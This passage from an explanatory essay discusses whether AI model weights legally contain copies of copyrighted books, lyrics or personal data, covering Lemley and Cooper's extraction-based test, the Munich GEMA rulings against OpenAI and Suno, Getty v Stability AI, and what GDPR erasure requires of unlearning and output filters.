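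US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it from that object. A disk that holds a model's weights is clearly a material object, but it is harder to decide whether the disk contains a book the model was trained on.

Lemley and Cooper compare models with a compressed photo file and with Microsoft Word. The compressed file looks nothing like the photo and loses some detail, but it contains a copy because it produces the same picture every time. Word has every letter needed to write *Hamlet*, but it doesn't contain a copy of the play, since someone has to type it in.

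They predict that courts will say **a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract**. This divides books into three groups:

- **Easy to extract.** Given a short opening, Llama 3.1 70B can produce the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word, with the same result each time. A court would probably say that it contains copies of both.
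- **Apparently impossible to extract.** Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *Sandman Slim* but didn't reproduce it even after thousands of attempts, so it probably doesn't contain a copy.
- **Extractable only with many attempts.** If a passage appears once in a thousand attempts, with different text each time, the model holds the ingredients for a copy but probably not the copy itself.

The third group is hard to define because the output depends on how someone uses the model. Suppose a passage has a probability of 0.1% and every other continuation is far less likely. Someone who samples tokens according to the model's probabilities will see the passage about once in a thousand attempts, but a program that searches for the most probable text may find it every time.

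Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that many studies confuse memorization with copying in the legal sense. They also argue that extraction depends too much on the prompt to show what the weights contain.

Lemley and Cooper reply that careful studies can rule out the prompt as the source of the text. One such test used sequels published after the model was trained. The model's probability of producing passages from them was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶, whereas researchers often take 10⁻³ as evidence of memorization. This is convincing evidence that the model learned the extracted text in training, though it doesn't settle what the law should call a copy.

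If a model contains a copy, it may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text. Everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, so developers of open-weight models could face greater damages. A court could also order that the model be destroyed.

A developer might still argue that the copying is fair use, or that it is trivial because guardrails keep users from reaching the copy. A court would have to extend existing law to accept the second argument. Lemley and Cooper would themselves prefer a rule based only on outputs. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, but by July 2026 he no longer had any clients.

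A legal test based on how easily a work can be extracted is fairly favourable to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes a novel very hard to extract, the model may no longer contain a legal copy, even if traces of the novel remain in the weights. On the MUSE benchmark, NPO with a KL penalty came close to making the *Harry Potter* novels this hard to extract, at least with ordinary prompts.

But whether extraction counts as easy depends on the best methods available, so a model that passes today could fail after someone invents a better one. It is also unclear whether a court would count extraction that requires further training. Lemley and Cooper cite research in which fine-tuning on some books made it possible to extract others. They note that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model that produces the text is no longer the one the developer deployed.

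### The Munich and London rulings

In November 2025, two European courts came to opposite conclusions about whether models contain copies. In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests for a song's text or chorus. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the reproduction to be a coincidence. It held that the weights contained the lyrics, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights they were.

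The Munich court found that both the memorization and the outputs infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending on appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Part of the case depended on whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the United Kingdom or distributed there. The judge held that it wasn't, because the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). In her view, they were only the product of patterns the model had learned in training.

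In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the question before and reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

The two rulings concerned different kinds of models, different evidence and different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Both results could fit Lemley and Cooper's test if it was easy to extract the lyrics from ChatGPT but not Getty's photographs from Stable Diffusion.

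A second Munich ruling is harder to reconcile with this account. In July 2026, the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, and the model had produced music similar to the original. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that GEMA had to enter the same prompt 4 times for the easiest song and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

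One success in 176 attempts is a rate of about 0.6%, which might put that song in Lemley and Cooper's third group. The court still found that the model had memorized it. The number of attempts helped Suno against a separate claim, that it had made the songs available on demand, because a user who needs 176 attempts to get a song can't get it whenever they choose.

The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in its model or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling isn't final. If it stands, using an output filter alone wouldn't comply with it, because the songs would still be in the weights.

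Fine-tuning might help Suno in practice, because the court inferred from the outputs that the model had stored the songs. If the model stopped producing them, GEMA would need other evidence. But that would only make a violation harder to prove. If an expert could recover the songs by training the model a little more, GEMA could argue that Suno was still storing them.

The London ruling has the opposite consequence. If weights that contain only learned patterns aren't a copy, the developer has nothing to remove from them, and copyright is a reason to control only the outputs. A win for Getty on appeal might not change this for hosted models. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights of the web version are on servers outside the United Kingdom, so only the downloadable version might infringe. Suno couldn't make the same argument in Germany, because it kept copies of its model on servers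 there.

The European Union's highest court may settle some of this in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. Bristows expects the case to address memorization (*GEMA v Suno*, 2026). An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini's answers if they infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

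### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the organization no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research.

The article doesn't mention AI models. If it applies to Anna Berg's request, the developer can delete the page with her address from its stored training data. It is less clear whether the developer also has to change the model. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume it does, but that lawyers and regulators are still debating this.

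The first issue is whether the model contains personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in December 2024 in its Opinion 28/2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
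- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident

The GDPR doesn't apply to a model itself if the model is anonymous. When regulators assess whether it is, they have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board also tells them to look at how well the model resists known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat its training data.

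Fine-tuning would have trouble meeting this standard. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could repeat the kind of audit that Hu and colleagues used to recover private details. Outsiders can only ask a hosted model questions, but the adversarial questions that Gupta and colleagues used would also count under the standard.

The Board's test also covers everyone in the training data. Even if a developer completely removed Anna Berg's address, the model might still reveal someone else's, so the removal alone wouldn't make the model anonymous. The GDPR would still apply, and the developer would still have to decide how to handle each request.

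Regulators are more flexible about how to do that. The Board's opinion mentions unlearning as one possible response when someone reports that a model has memorized their data. In guidance from 2025, the French regulator, CNIL, favours retraining where the effort is proportionate and accepts robust output filters where it isn't. In July 2026, the Board adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, but these mainly affect what developers may collect.

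Suppression also has an older precedent. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to keep certain links out of search results for a person's name in EU countries, but didn't have to remove them worldwide or delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest equivalent for AI models. They expect regulators to ask whether a developer made a reasonable effort, and to judge this by how hard the information is to extract afterwards.

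By that standard, fine-tuning could be an acceptable response to Anna Berg's request even though it doesn't erase her address. A filter might be just as acceptable for a hosted model, but probably not for an open-weight model, which people can run without the filter.
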